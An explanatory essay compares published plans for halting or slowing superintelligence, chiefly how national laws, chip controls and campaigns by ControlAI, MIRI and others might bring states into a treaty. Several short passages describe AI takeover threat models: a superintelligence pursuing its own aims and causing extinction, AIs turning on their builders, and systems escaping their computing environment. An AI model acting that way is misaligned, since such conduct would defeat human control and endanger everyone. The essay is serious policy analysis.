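# How plans to halt superintelligence expect national measures to bring other states into a treaty

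## What do the halt plans ask countries to do first?

Superintelligence (also called artificial superintelligence, or ASI) is AI that substantially exceeds humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but several leading AI companies have made it their stated goal. In response, a handful of research and campaign groups have published halt plans since 2024, which propose to prohibit superintelligence, or delay it for a long time, through national law and international agreement. Under most of these plans, one country or a few would adopt laws, licences, chip tracking and new regulators before there is a world treaty, and the rest of the world would join later.

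The fear behind the plans comes from how companies make AI. An automated training process adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, and nobody can tell from those numbers why the model made a particular choice or what it would do in circumstances unlike its training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that developers are not on track to solve this problem before they build a superintelligence. They think a superintelligence with aims of its own would plausibly cause human extinction, either on purpose, to stop people from making rival AIs, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. The likelihood is disputed. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform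 humans at every task. A government might also want a halt because it fears mass unemployment, misuse or an unstable arms race, so the signatories to a treaty need not agree on why they are signing.

A halt in one country does not stop the others. Each developer may wish that nobody would build superintelligence and still carry on, because a rival would otherwise get there first. This is a collective-action problem, in which choices that look sensible to each party lead to a result that none of them wants. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) give rough estimates of how long a halt could last before others caught up. If the United States paused alone, China might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China stopped together but enforced nothing on anyone else, a third party would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both figures are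 guesses about the time needed to reach today's frontier, which may itself be some way from superintelligence.

### The plans

The oldest detailed plan, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024), dates from October 2024 and splits the work into phases. In Phase 0, countries immediately pass laws and set up institutions to prevent AI that nobody can control. Phase 1 adds international institutions so that rivalry between states does not undo the laws, and Phase 2 turns to the science of safe and powerful AI. Andrea Miotti directs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for these measures. Two days after *A Narrow Path* came out, the campaign group PauseAI (2024) issued a version of its own proposal, which would ban training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control.

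Two more proposals followed in March 2025. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes national limits on computing power and strict legal liability for the most dangerous systems, followed by an agreement between the United States, China and others. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews earlier treaty proposals and recommends a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would require rigorous oversight of AI development above a set amount of computing power. MIRI published its draft agreement that November, with the United States and China leading the initial coalition.

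*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* reverses that order by having a group of middle powers sign a treaty first and put pressure on the United States and China. A middle power is a state with real economic or diplomatic weight that cannot compete with those two countries at the AI frontier.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and known as Plan A, is the newest of the plans. It would slow AI rather than halt it. In its scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the United States and China cap AI capability and raise the cap together. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Plan A belongs in the comparison because a slowdown, like a halt, fails if a capable state stays outside the agreement and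 keeps going.

### What the laws would measure

An inspector cannot measure intelligence directly, so most of the plans set their legal limits by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The proposed limits differ widely. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor it from 10²² upwards. PauseAI sets the limit at 10²⁵, with alternative triggers for model size and expected capability. Aguirre starts with a cap of 10²⁷, which in March 2025 was more than any existing system had used. The loosest ban therefore allows a thousand times as much computation as the strictest. The strictest would also have ruled out some existing models, such as China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. States that agreed to a halt in principle could still argue for a long time about whose industry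 it would hit.

A fixed compute threshold also permits stronger models every year, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti proposed adding a performance test. An AI that did better than human remote workers would count as having crossed the threshold, however much compute it took to train.

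Verification lets states check that others are keeping the agreement. It matters most between rivals, who will not take each other's word, and it is practical only because frontier training needs thousands of specialised, expensive chips. Scher and colleagues propose that members locate existing chips through supply-chain records, power consumption, inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence work, and track new ones from the factory onward. Under their plan, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (an Nvidia data-centre chip; 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored site. Aguirre describes a check built into the chip. The chip replies to a signed message, and because no signal can travel faster than light, the delay puts an upper limit on how far away the chip can be.

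These tools are at very different stages of development. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, judged that governments could track chip shipments and inspect data centres with existing technology, but that location tracking built into chips had no working prototype. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to Plan A, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the monitoring equipment for the plan's data centres would take one to two years to get ready.

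### The plans side by side

| Plan | Who moves first | First measures | Who must join for it to work | What should bring them in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | Individual countries, immediately | Licences tied to training compute; bans on dangerous capabilities such as AI that improves AI; safety justifications | Every state able to build ASI | An international agency, shared benefits from a joint laboratory, sanctions on defectors |
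| PauseAI | Individual countries, above all the United States | A pause on training beyond GPT-4 | All UN member states | A summit that ends in a treaty |
| *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre) | The United States and China, each by its own decision | Compute reporting and caps, strict liability, licensing | The United States, China and others | Self-interest and common interest, backed by controls in the chips |
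| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (*International Agreements on AI Safety*) | The treaty's parties, together | Oversight above a compute threshold | States whose developers would cross the threshold | Incentives to take part |
| MIRI's draft (Scher and colleagues) | The United States and China, together | A ban on large training runs, chip tracking, limits on research | All countries | The two powers' influence, security, access to AI infrastructure, sanctions, force as a last resort |
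| Middle-powers agreement (*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*) | A coalition that needs neither superpower | Export controls on AI hardware and software, import limits on AI services | Eventually the superpowers too | The growing cost of staying out, and escalating penalties |
| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | The United States and China, together | Joint control of new chips, audited data centres, a shared ceiling on capability | The two powers, then other states with major AI programmes or a part in chip production | Data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth |

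Most of these plans specify thresholds to the order of magnitude but spend only a sentence or two on why a reluctant government would sign. Scher and colleagues expect other countries to join "once they understand AI risks better", but admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist anywhere.

There is also disagreement about how much the other countries matter. Astral Codex Ten treats their joining a deal already concluded by the two powers as a nice gesture, arguing that no third country can do much with AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that these countries could catch up in a couple of years. Part of the difference comes from the design of the plans. Plan A lets the frontier keep advancing and puts the chip supply under joint control, so other countries would have to chase it with little hardware, whereas a strict halt would keep the frontier where it is. But MIRI's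 draft also controls chips, so the estimate of a couple of years seems to describe what would happen if the two powers stopped and did nothing about anyone else.

### Starting alone

The plans that call on single countries to act now face a collective-action problem that is visible in their own texts. *A Narrow Path* says that its Phase 0 measures, if executed correctly, "should prevent anyone from developing artificial superintelligence for the next 20 years". But a British licence has no force over a laboratory in Hangzhou. The measures can stop everyone only if every state capable of building superintelligence adopts them, and the institutions meant to hold rival states to them are not due until the next phase.

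Miotti seems to have the wider reading in mind. In the Future of Life Institute interview he spoke of robust safety policies "in all major AI players", and he explained the 20-year figure as a forcing function, a way to ask whether the measures, if all were in place, would really hold that long. On this reading, the sentence about "anyone" is a claim about how well the measures would work once everybody had them, and it doesn't explain how everybody would come to have them. Miotti and colleagues also rule out a single state imposing the measures, since they want states to coordinate the response. That leaves persuasion, and ControlAI's *How to Help* describes a campaign to win over policymakers in as many countries as possible.

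PauseAI comes closer to contradicting itself. It says individual countries "can and should implement this measure right now", especially the United States, which is home to virtually all the leading companies. Its next paragraph concedes that nobody can expect countries to risk their competitive advantage "for a long time" if others do not pause too. The two claims are just about consistent, since a country could pause briefly while diplomats negotiate, but the pause might have to end before they reach a treaty. The European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to get from proposal to force, according to Aguirre, compared with MIRI's six months. The EU's governments already share a parliament and a court, whereas PauseAI wants every UN member to sign.

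The six-month estimate may be too pessimistic. Daniel Kokotajlo, another Plan A author, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing the United States would also slow China. He now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it, a position closer to the national-first plans than his own scenario is. If he is right about China's reliance on American progress, a country that adopts such measures before its rivals has more time than the gap alone suggests, though nobody has shown how much more.

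Aguirre is the most cautious of the three about what one country can do alone. He writes that developers can usually avoid a local ban by moving elsewhere, so states must agree internationally to prohibit superintelligence. Individual countries can begin with liability and licensing for less powerful systems. He wants China and the United States each to decide independently against building superintelligence before they negotiate, because outsiders have rarely kept major powers from a technology those powers strongly want.

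In a footnote, he allows one exception, saying that the nature of AI computation permits "something of a hybrid" between local and international control. One firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of the chips. A rule that binds those firms also affects laboratories in countries that never agreed to it. Barnett and colleagues take the idea furthest with a moratorium on the production of new AI chips, which they think a state might impose unilaterally as a last resort. Such a national measure could slow "anyone", but only if the country imposing it controls part of the supply chain, which most countries do not.

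### From the first countries to the rest

The plans depend on five mechanisms to bring in states that don't join at first. The first is example, in which a government restrains its own developers and others copy it, either because they respect the policy or because they can no longer use the excuse that nobody else is doing it. Demonstration changes what governments believe, through either a halt that visibly works or what Aguirre calls "a pretty significant AI-caused disaster". Trade pressure is the main tool of the middle-powers agreement, whose members close their markets in AI goods and services to outsiders, so staying out becomes more expensive with each new member. Chip control lets the states that host the few essential manufacturers decide who can train a large model. Sanctions and force are for a state that keeps developing artificial superintelligence (ASI) anyway. In MIRI's *Summary*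 of its draft, they range from asset restrictions to targeted cyber and military operations against the state's ASI development facilities.

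## How does ControlAI expect a national ban to spread?

ControlAI plans to run the same campaign in many countries at once, until a few powerful governments want a treaty enough to negotiate one. Those governments would then bargain with the rest or put pressure on them. ControlAI mostly doesn't expect a national ban to spread by itself. A ban in one country helps mainly because it could commit that country's government to asking others for a treaty.

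The original proposal, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), was for states to agree by treaty on a ceiling for computing power and ban the development of any AI system above it. A year later, *A Narrow Path* put national laws first and international institutions later, in Phase 1.

### What Phase 1 offers a government

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti gave more detail on the Phase 0 rules. Besides requiring licences and banning AI that improves AI, they would forbid systems that can break out of their computing environment and would cap the computing power of any single data centre. The cap also matters for diplomacy, because a state that decided to cheat would have to smuggle in extra chips and then, by Miotti's estimate, spend years training the forbidden model, which would give other states time to notice.

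Miotti said that if there were only national laws, a government that had restrained its companies would watch other countries race ahead and start to ask, "Why am I limiting myself?"

Phase 1 offers that government an inspectorate and a joint laboratory. The inspectorate, the International AI Safety Commission, is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material does not end up in weapons. The commission would monitor stocks of AI chips and make sure that every member has a working licensing system, and members could also watch each other. These checks would give a government some assurance that its rivals had stopped too. The laboratory, GUARD (Global Unit for AI Research and Development), would do research too risky for private companies and share the results with the signatory countries after proving them safe. States that broke the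 agreement would face sanctions.

The interviewer asked how this would look to Nigeria, which might hope to grow faster by staying out. Miotti pointed to the danger of extinction, which Nigeria shares with everyone else, and to GUARD's discoveries. The interviewer asked whether Nigeria would really receive those discoveries, since many would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Miotti agreed that many would be, and said GUARD might have to release some only to participating governments.

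Nigeria might still find this a good deal, since it has little prospect of building comparable AI itself. The countries whose membership matters most, such as China, have much less to gain. China would have to give up its own programme for a share in a laboratory that doesn't exist yet, with no guarantee about which results the laboratory would release.

When the interviewer asked how the United States and China would ever agree, Miotti cited the IAEA, the Biological Weapons Convention and the bans on human cloning as cases in which rivals had agreed before. He added that the alternative to cooperation was war between nuclear powers. His examples show that hostile states can agree to leave a technology alone, but he did not say whether earlier national laws helped bring about those agreements.

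Others noticed the gap in June 2025, when the research organisation Apart Research held a short competition to find weaknesses in *A Narrow Path*. In one entry, copied in Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, Gideon Daniel Giftson T concluded that states would need more incentives to sign. A reviewer agreed about the "lack of incentives to join the treaty system as formulated in Phase 0". A competition entry is not a thorough study, but the complaint about Phase 0 seems right. A government would have to accept the burdens immediately, while the rewards come in Phase 1, so the countries that act earliest would bear those burdens longest.

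### From public awareness to a coalition

ControlAI then built a campaign on the principles of the book *A Narrow Path*, as it explains in *Designing the DIP*. The first step of ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* is to design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. The second is to inform every relevant person in the democratic process, from legislators to journalists, and persuade them to take a position. ControlAI uses the same policy brief in every country and calls it "country-agnostic". It suggests that the AI safety institutes that several countries have set up, which can only advise for now, could become the regulators.

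In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour set out the steps they expect to lead to an international ban. First, the public and legislators learn that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Their concern reaches the executive, the part of government that negotiates on security, through elections, polls, parliamentary pressure, the news and private conversations. When enough of these push in the same direction, the government makes an international ban one of its top priorities. Several such governments form a "sufficiently powerful initial coalition", which then brings in the holdouts with "an expensive combination of carrots and sticks".

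Miotti and colleagues think that lack of awareness is the main obstacle. Most of the legislators they meet have never heard anyone explain the extinction risk, and a single frank conversation often wins their support. Awareness has to be widespread, because a government can ignore a demand that comes from one small faction. It also has to be about extinction in particular, because a ban would require a country to give up economic and military advantages, and a government with only a vague worry about AI would settle for a measure that gives up less.

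ControlAI expects less opposition than most political campaigns face, since almost nobody wants to die and the danger is the same for every party and income group. By the same reasoning, it expects the interests of different countries to align "as long as there is a significant risk" of extinction. A lot depends on whether the risk is significant and whether governments believe it is. A government that puts the risk at 1% may still think the military advantage is worth it, and its interests would then differ from those of a government that puts the risk at 50%. ControlAI's remedy is to brief more people, which only works in countries where it can get people to listen.

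In this plan, countries have very little influence on one another before the coalition forms. Miotti and colleagues say their public list of British supporters makes it easier for legislators in other countries to take a similar stance. Otherwise, the plan relies on a separate campaign in each country. They say that with $50 million a year, ControlAI could match its British effort in every other G7 country and in the EU's institutions.

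Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, proposes a simpler plan in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. Britain would ban the development of superintelligence at home, then build a coalition of states for a global ban. He thinks Britain is well placed to do this because it hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023 and set up the first national AI safety institute. He does not say which states would join first or what Britain would offer them, and relies instead on the claim that no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control. A British ban would affect Google DeepMind, a leading developer based in London, although its American parent company could move the work abroad.

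In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, also published in June 2026, Miotti (2026) argues that the United States should act first. It should ban superintelligence at home, make prevention elsewhere a national policy, and work out an agreement with other countries. Miotti, ControlAI's director, thus urges the US government to do roughly what Browne urges the UK government to do. The two proposals are compatible if both governments act. If only one does, which one matters a great deal, because most of the leading companies are American.

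### What the campaign's numbers measure

ControlAI has made the most progress in Britain. Miotti and colleagues report that more than 110 MPs and peers have backed its campaign statement, about half of those it briefed. The House of Lords has held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk. Legislators have spoken or written publicly about the subject 21 times after a ControlAI briefing.

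In Canada, a single employee with no previous policy experience briefed 89 legislators in about half a year, and Parliament held several hearings on the risks of AI. Of the eight witnesses that Miotti and colleagues name, three worked for ControlAI and three more for MIRI or the Future of Life Institute, so the hearings are better evidence that campaigners had access to Parliament than that legislators agreed with them. The younger American campaign, with about one member of staff, briefed 18 members of Congress in person and more than 90 congressional offices in five months. By June 2026, according to Miotti, more than 150 lawmakers across Britain and Canada were warning of the extinction threat and calling for binding limits, "up to a ban".

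This is a lot for an organisation that had fewer than 15 people in 2025, but the British statement asks for less than ControlAI's plan needs. It declares that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". It does not mention a ban or a treaty, so a legislator who wanted safety tests and licences for AI companies, but did not want to stop any of them, could sign it.

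ControlAI might answer that the statement is a stepping stone. It deliberately chooses intermediate goals that it can count, and each public supporter makes the next one easier to recruit. This is a reasonable way to run a campaign, but it means the best-known figure, 110, counts people who have accepted the warning and a mild version of the remedy. The rate of one in two probably also overstates how persuasive the briefings are, because legislators who agree to a meeting about extinction are likely to be more open to the subject than those who decline.

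*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* compares ControlAI's recruitment of legislators with that of eight other British campaigns, taking into account the rate of recruitment, staff numbers and the advantages each campaign had at launch. One of these, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, helped bring about the Climate Change Act of 2008, so a campaign of this kind can lead to a national law. Recruitment rates in one parliament do not show whether a second country would follow.

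Better evidence came in September 2026, when the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would ban the development of superintelligence in Britain, create criminal offences to enforce the ban, and require the government to seek an international agreement on a global prohibition. Under that duty, a national ban would lead directly to at least a British request for treaty talks.

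Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, published a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill. As Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, they also asked him to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement and build "a coalition of the willing". These signatures are stronger evidence of support than the 110, because the letter explicitly asks for the ban and the agreement. The signatories make up roughly one in twenty members of the two houses.

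The government turned them down. It does not think the bill takes the right approach, though BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI* quotes it as "exploring future interventions". Parliament scheduled the second reading for 13 November, but Out-Law notes that private members' bills very rarely become law because they lack parliamentary time and government support. This was the first serious test of whether concerned legislators could persuade the executive to act. One refusal in the first week of a bill's life proves little about what a larger campaign could do. Still, a treaty needs the support of governments, and nothing in ControlAI's figures shows a government changing its position.

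In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented their own bill on 23 September, as ABC News reported in *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has written its rules. Out-Law had already judged such a bill unlikely to get far because it conflicted with the policy of the Trump administration and the Republican majority in Congress.

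The two bills define superintelligence differently. The British bill defines it as AI that could damage national security because it can neutralise or circumvent the human authorities. The American bill also covers any AI that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, even if it could not overcome those authorities. If both passed, a company could break the American law with a system that was legal in Britain. The two countries would then have to negotiate a shared definition before they could offer a common text to a third.

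### One chance in ten

Miotti and colleagues put the chance of winning an international ban at about 10% with a budget of $50 million a year, and about 30% with $500 million. Few campaign groups publish odds like these for their own success. They describe the numbers as mostly gut feeling and list the barriers they had in mind:

1. ControlAI keeps a good internal culture while it grows extremely fast.
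2. Its estimates, such as the number of ad views per dollar, hold at least at their lower bounds.
3. The method works at around $50 million a year, and the money keeps coming if an agreement takes longer than a year.
4. The issue becomes one of the ten most salient in the United States and in two or three other major countries.
5. The governments that champion a ban act on a correct understanding of the danger.
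6. The major powers, including the United States and China, conclude that taking part serves their interests, or else the coalition is strong enough to deter those who stay out.

Most of the list is about the campaign and the countries where it runs. The last item covers other states joining the treaty, along with everything else that has to happen between states.

ControlAI gives no separate figures for the six barriers, but suppose, as an illustration, that they were equally hard. A 10% chance of clearing all six would then mean about a 68% chance of clearing each one once the earlier ones were cleared, because 0.68 to the sixth power is about 0.1. That sounds fair for a barrier such as a young organisation's office culture. For the major powers, it would mean that once a few countries cared strongly about extinction risk, the United States, China and the others would be about twice as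 likely as not to join or to submit to deterrence.

| Chance that the major powers join or that the coalition deters them | Overall chance if the other five barriers stay at 68% each | What the other five would have to average for an overall 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 10% | 68% |
| 40% | 6% | 76% |
| 20% | 3% | 87% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 100% |

ControlAI's two budgets allow another rough check. Money buys advocates and advertising, which help most with the barriers inside each country. If it makes no difference to what the major powers do at the end, the rise in the odds of success from 10% at the smaller budget to 30% at the larger one has to come entirely from the other five barriers. The joint chance of overcoming those five cannot exceed 100%, so the chance of success with the major powers must be at least 30%. If that chance were only 5%, no budget could lift the overall odds above 5%. A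 richer campaign might also produce a larger coalition, which would raise the chance of success with the major powers and weaken this argument somewhat. ControlAI does not say how much of the improvement it expects from a larger coalition.

### Where China comes in

ControlAI prioritises the G7 because it includes all the most powerful countries that ControlAI is confident "can be influenced democratically". China is not among them. It has no competitive national elections, and no legislator there could embarrass the leadership with a bill like Sobel's. With another $5 million a year, ControlAI could keep a presence in almost all G20 countries, but its budget describes no programme aimed at China.

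ControlAI's plan therefore deals with China last, when the coalition offers incentives and threatens penalties. China could also decide to support a ban on its own. Its government values control highly, so it has reasons to dislike a machine that nobody controls, and it could change course without first winning over voters. Perhaps a few dozen people would have to be convinced, but ControlAI's methods, which rely on constituents' letters, public declarations and open debate, would do little to convince them.

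The domestic rules in *A Narrow Path* also fit China badly. The plan calls for national regulators that are adequately independent of politicians and can shut down a training run or dissolve a company. Chinese regulators answer to the Party and the state. Local officials, who gain from investment and growth, would have reasons to protect a successful AI company in their region from inspection. Other states would then doubt that China would halt development after signing, which would make it harder for them to sign.

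A treaty may be able to solve this problem by requiring competent regulators and outside inspection, but not independence. China's civil nuclear regulators are not independent of the Party either, yet the IAEA works with them and carries out inspections in the country. Dropping the demand for independence would make Chinese compliance easier to check, but it would not give China a reason to join, and the reasons it has now may weaken. While Chinese developers need foreign chips, staying out of an agreement could hurt them a good deal. If China learns to make equally good chips in quantity, staying out would hurt them less, and GUARD's research may also look less attractive.

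ControlAI replies in the second half of its last barrier that a powerful enough coalition could deter China from building superintelligence even if China does not join. The middle-powers agreement applies the same idea to both superpowers. Counting deterrence as well as accession improves the odds. For example, if China had a 30% chance of joining, and deterrence worked in a fifth of the cases where it refused, the chance that it either joined or was deterred would be 44%. Both inputs are invented, and ControlAI does not estimate either.

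Miotti names export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation as means of deterrence. In the 2024 interview with the Future of Life Institute, he had said that "forcing a nuclear power is quite tricky" and that states should try cooperation before war. Taken together, the two statements leave the coalition with pressure short of war, which would have to stop a government that might believe superintelligence was about to make it the strongest power in the world.

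A coalition with that much weight would almost certainly have to include the United States. ControlAI seems to recognise this, since it would spend about 60% of its advertising budget there. If the United States joined, American companies would also have to stop developing superintelligence. Otherwise, Beijing would have good reason to see any pressure from the coalition as an attempt to hold back a competitor.

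## Why do MIRI and the AI Futures Project start with the United States and China?

MIRI and the AI Futures Project start with the United States and China at the same time. In their plans, the two leading AI powers settle the terms between themselves, and other states later join under those terms. ControlAI's plan, by contrast, deals with China last.

Scher and colleagues think a halt by the United States alone would gain only about six months, so stopping first would achieve little. An American law therefore has a different purpose in MIRI's plan than in ControlAI's. MIRI expects both governments to take similar steps at home at about the same time, rather than China copying the United States. Those steps would give each government the records, staff and equipment it needs to check on the other.

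### From a pledge to a treaty

Scher and colleagues describe one possible route in six stages, which they call a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. The first four stages lead to the agreement. In the last two, the world uses the time gained to solve the problem of making superintelligence safe, and eventually builds it. The report lists most of the domestic measures separately, but they can be matched to the stages fairly naturally.

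| Stage | What the two governments do together | What each does at home | What the domestic step is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pledges | Rule out some uses of AI, including first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals and elections | Starts tracking chips and AI research, and funds work on verification | Gives the government a count of its own chips that it can later declare |
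| 2. Regular contact | Open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on the most consequential systems, and announce large training runs in advance | Arranges for AI companies to keep officials informed, and sets up a team to assess models | Lets the government vouch for what it reports |
| 3. Tested limits | Negotiate a training ban and chip controls, and try out verification methods | Prepares monitored data centres and trains staff | Shows whether the checks work before anyone relies on them |
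| 4. Agreement | Bring the treaty into force and seek more members | Bans large training runs, registers chip clusters and empowers an enforcement agency | Makes compliance something the other side can inspect |

The advance notices in the second stage are meant to make a government less likely to mistake very rapid improvement in its rival's AI for preparation for an attack. The yearly reports would cover each system's purpose, hardware and location but leave out its weights and algorithms, so neither side would have to hand over its technology.

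Governments would have to start tracking chips before the treaty took force, because they could not meet its monitoring deadlines if they only started counting on the first day. Scher and colleagues want monitoring to begin that day at every cluster with more computing power than 10,000 H100s, and to reach clusters above 1,000 by the tenth day.

Other countries come in gradually. From the second stage, they can volunteer information about their own data centres and large models, using forms the two powers have already tried out. In the third, they make commitments of their own. By the time the treaty opened to them, some would have practised complying with it. This is sensible because joining would then be a smaller step.

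It is less clear what would move the two powers from one stage to the next. Successful trials could persuade a president that the other side would be caught if it cheated, but they would not make the president want a limit. MIRI suggests that the political will could come from a crisis or near miss, public pressure, or policymakers who understand the danger better, all of which lie outside the staged process.

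The process may also be too slow. START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, followed nine years of intermittent negotiation. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says his median estimate for when AI will fully automate AI research is the end of 2028. A slow process also gives cheats time to prepare. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, points out that a government expecting inspectors in a year might use that time to build a secret data centre.

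### A council of two

The United States and China are the initial members of the Executive Council that governs MIRI's treaty. The Council sets policy and the budget, approves short-notice inspections, and appoints the head of the Coalition Technical Body, which coordinates chip tracking and updates the thresholds. The Council acts only by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body can change a threshold alone, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

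The vetoes protect each rival from the other, since neither can loosen the rules or turn them against the other by itself. They could also cause deadlock. If American intelligence suspected a hidden data centre in China, an inspection would need approval from the Council, where China could veto it. Washington would learn something from a refusal, and both powers would keep using their own intelligence services. But inspections seem to be a weaker check on the treaty's two most important members than on any other.

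The other members have much less power. They can recommend amendments, which the Council can ignore, and attend a review conference every three years. The Council can also invite some of them to its debates. Scher and colleagues leave room for more Council members but deliberately do not name any, and according to MIRI's summary, the Council may never grow beyond two members.

The rules for these members would cover even quite small projects. A training run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, who must be physically present. Sixteen H100s, about what a well-funded university laboratory has, can do that much computation in a week. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a model for two weeks on that hardware would have to host inspectors from two foreign governments, unless the technical body had exempted that kind of work.

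Scher and colleagues nevertheless expect a coalition led by the two powers to attract nearly all other states. The most concrete reason they give is access to hardware. Only members may operate large clusters of AI chips, so joining lets a country keep using existing AI under supervision. Countries that stay out lose their supply of chips. The Council's members also fund the regular budget, so other countries can join without paying for it.

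The treaty would also require both OpenAI and DeepSeek to stop training at a fixed limit. Scher and colleagues hardly mention this benefit, but it may matter more to a government such as France's or India's, which has no say over what either company trains now and would still have no vote under the treaty. A state that fears domination by either superpower could reasonably prefer a fixed limit to an open race.

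The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) also provides a precedent. It has 191 parties, even though it lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else. In his 2025 talk, Scher says the other states are compensated with access to civilian nuclear power. MIRI's draft similarly offers states permitted use of AI chips. The NPT is a somewhat weaker precedent for the Council, because the IAEA, which carries out NPT inspections, has a board of 35 countries.

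Scher and colleagues mostly assert the rest of the claim. They do not examine the likely reluctant states individually or ask what each would want. They also concede that the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and other countries with large economies or armies, will join only if the agreement serves their interests. The two powers may therefore have the least influence over these countries, which are the best placed to build a rival system.

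MIRI's argument also requires more than "nearly all" states to join. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the NPT and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left it and built them too. The world has survived those exceptions so far, but MIRI believes it would not survive one superintelligence, so its draft cannot rely only on attracting states to join.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) instead urges "bridge powers" to develop frontier AI together, as European states did with Airbus, before they become more dependent on the United States and China. It estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power. A government that accepts this analysis may think MIRI's Council would make that dependence permanent. A halt would address part of the worry, because no country would be pulling further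 ahead. But the two Council members could later agree to raise the thresholds and resume development, and no other treaty member could stop them.

Taiwan needs a separate arrangement, since most of the world's AI chips come from its factories and its status is disputed. Scher and colleagues would model it on nuclear practice. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts inspections under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. A similar declaration would bring Taiwan's chip factories under the AI treaty without anyone having to settle whether it is a state.

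### Plan A and the enforced tie

The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A rather than forecasting it. In its scenario, American leaders see AI advancing towards an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up their own improvement by doing AI research. The leaders conclude that they cannot control the situation while the race continues. The president proposes joint regulation to China, which accepts.

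In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the United States and China declare their computing infrastructure, and the whole world pauses new training. After long negotiations, training resumes under shared rules that require frontier companies to publish their algorithms. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* calls the deal "trustless", meaning that each side should find it worthwhile even if it expects the other to cheat whenever it can.

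Astral Codex Ten explains that China has reason to accept because its leaders share some of the American worries about disruption and loss of control, and because they are losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve their position. The scenario assumes American wisdom "by narrative fiat", in Scott Alexander's phrase, while every other country has to behave believably.

This does not explain why an American president would give up the country's lead in computing power, which is harder to explain than why China would sign. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the research organisation Forethought, gives the shares of world computing power in the scenario. Before the deal, the United States has 80%, China 8% and everyone else 12%. By 2040, the shares are 35%, 20% and 45%. The American lead over China falls from ten to one to less than two to one.

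In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox wrote up, Kokotajlo compares the American position to that of the leading nuclear powers when they accepted limits on themselves to get a non-proliferation deal. He thinks the case for restraint is stronger with AI, because nuclear weapons rarely threaten their owner, whereas he believes that under current conditions AIs would more likely than not turn on the people who built them. An American could also fear that whoever controlled superintelligence would end democracy at home.

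The strength of these reasons depends on who is ahead and how large the danger looks. Suppose a country scores victory in the race as 1, a tie as 0.5 and defeat as 0, and that a tie removes the risk of extinction. A country with a 20% chance of winning prefers the tie at any level of risk. A country with an 80% chance would rather race if there is no danger. If it believes the race carries a 10% risk of extinction, it should take the tie as long as it scores extinction below −2.2, which almost anyone would. If it puts the risk at 1%, it should take the tie only if it scores extinction below about −29. If the two countries are equally likely to win, any risk makes both prefer the tie. The scores are invented, but they suggest that the best time for a deal is when neither side is confident of winning.

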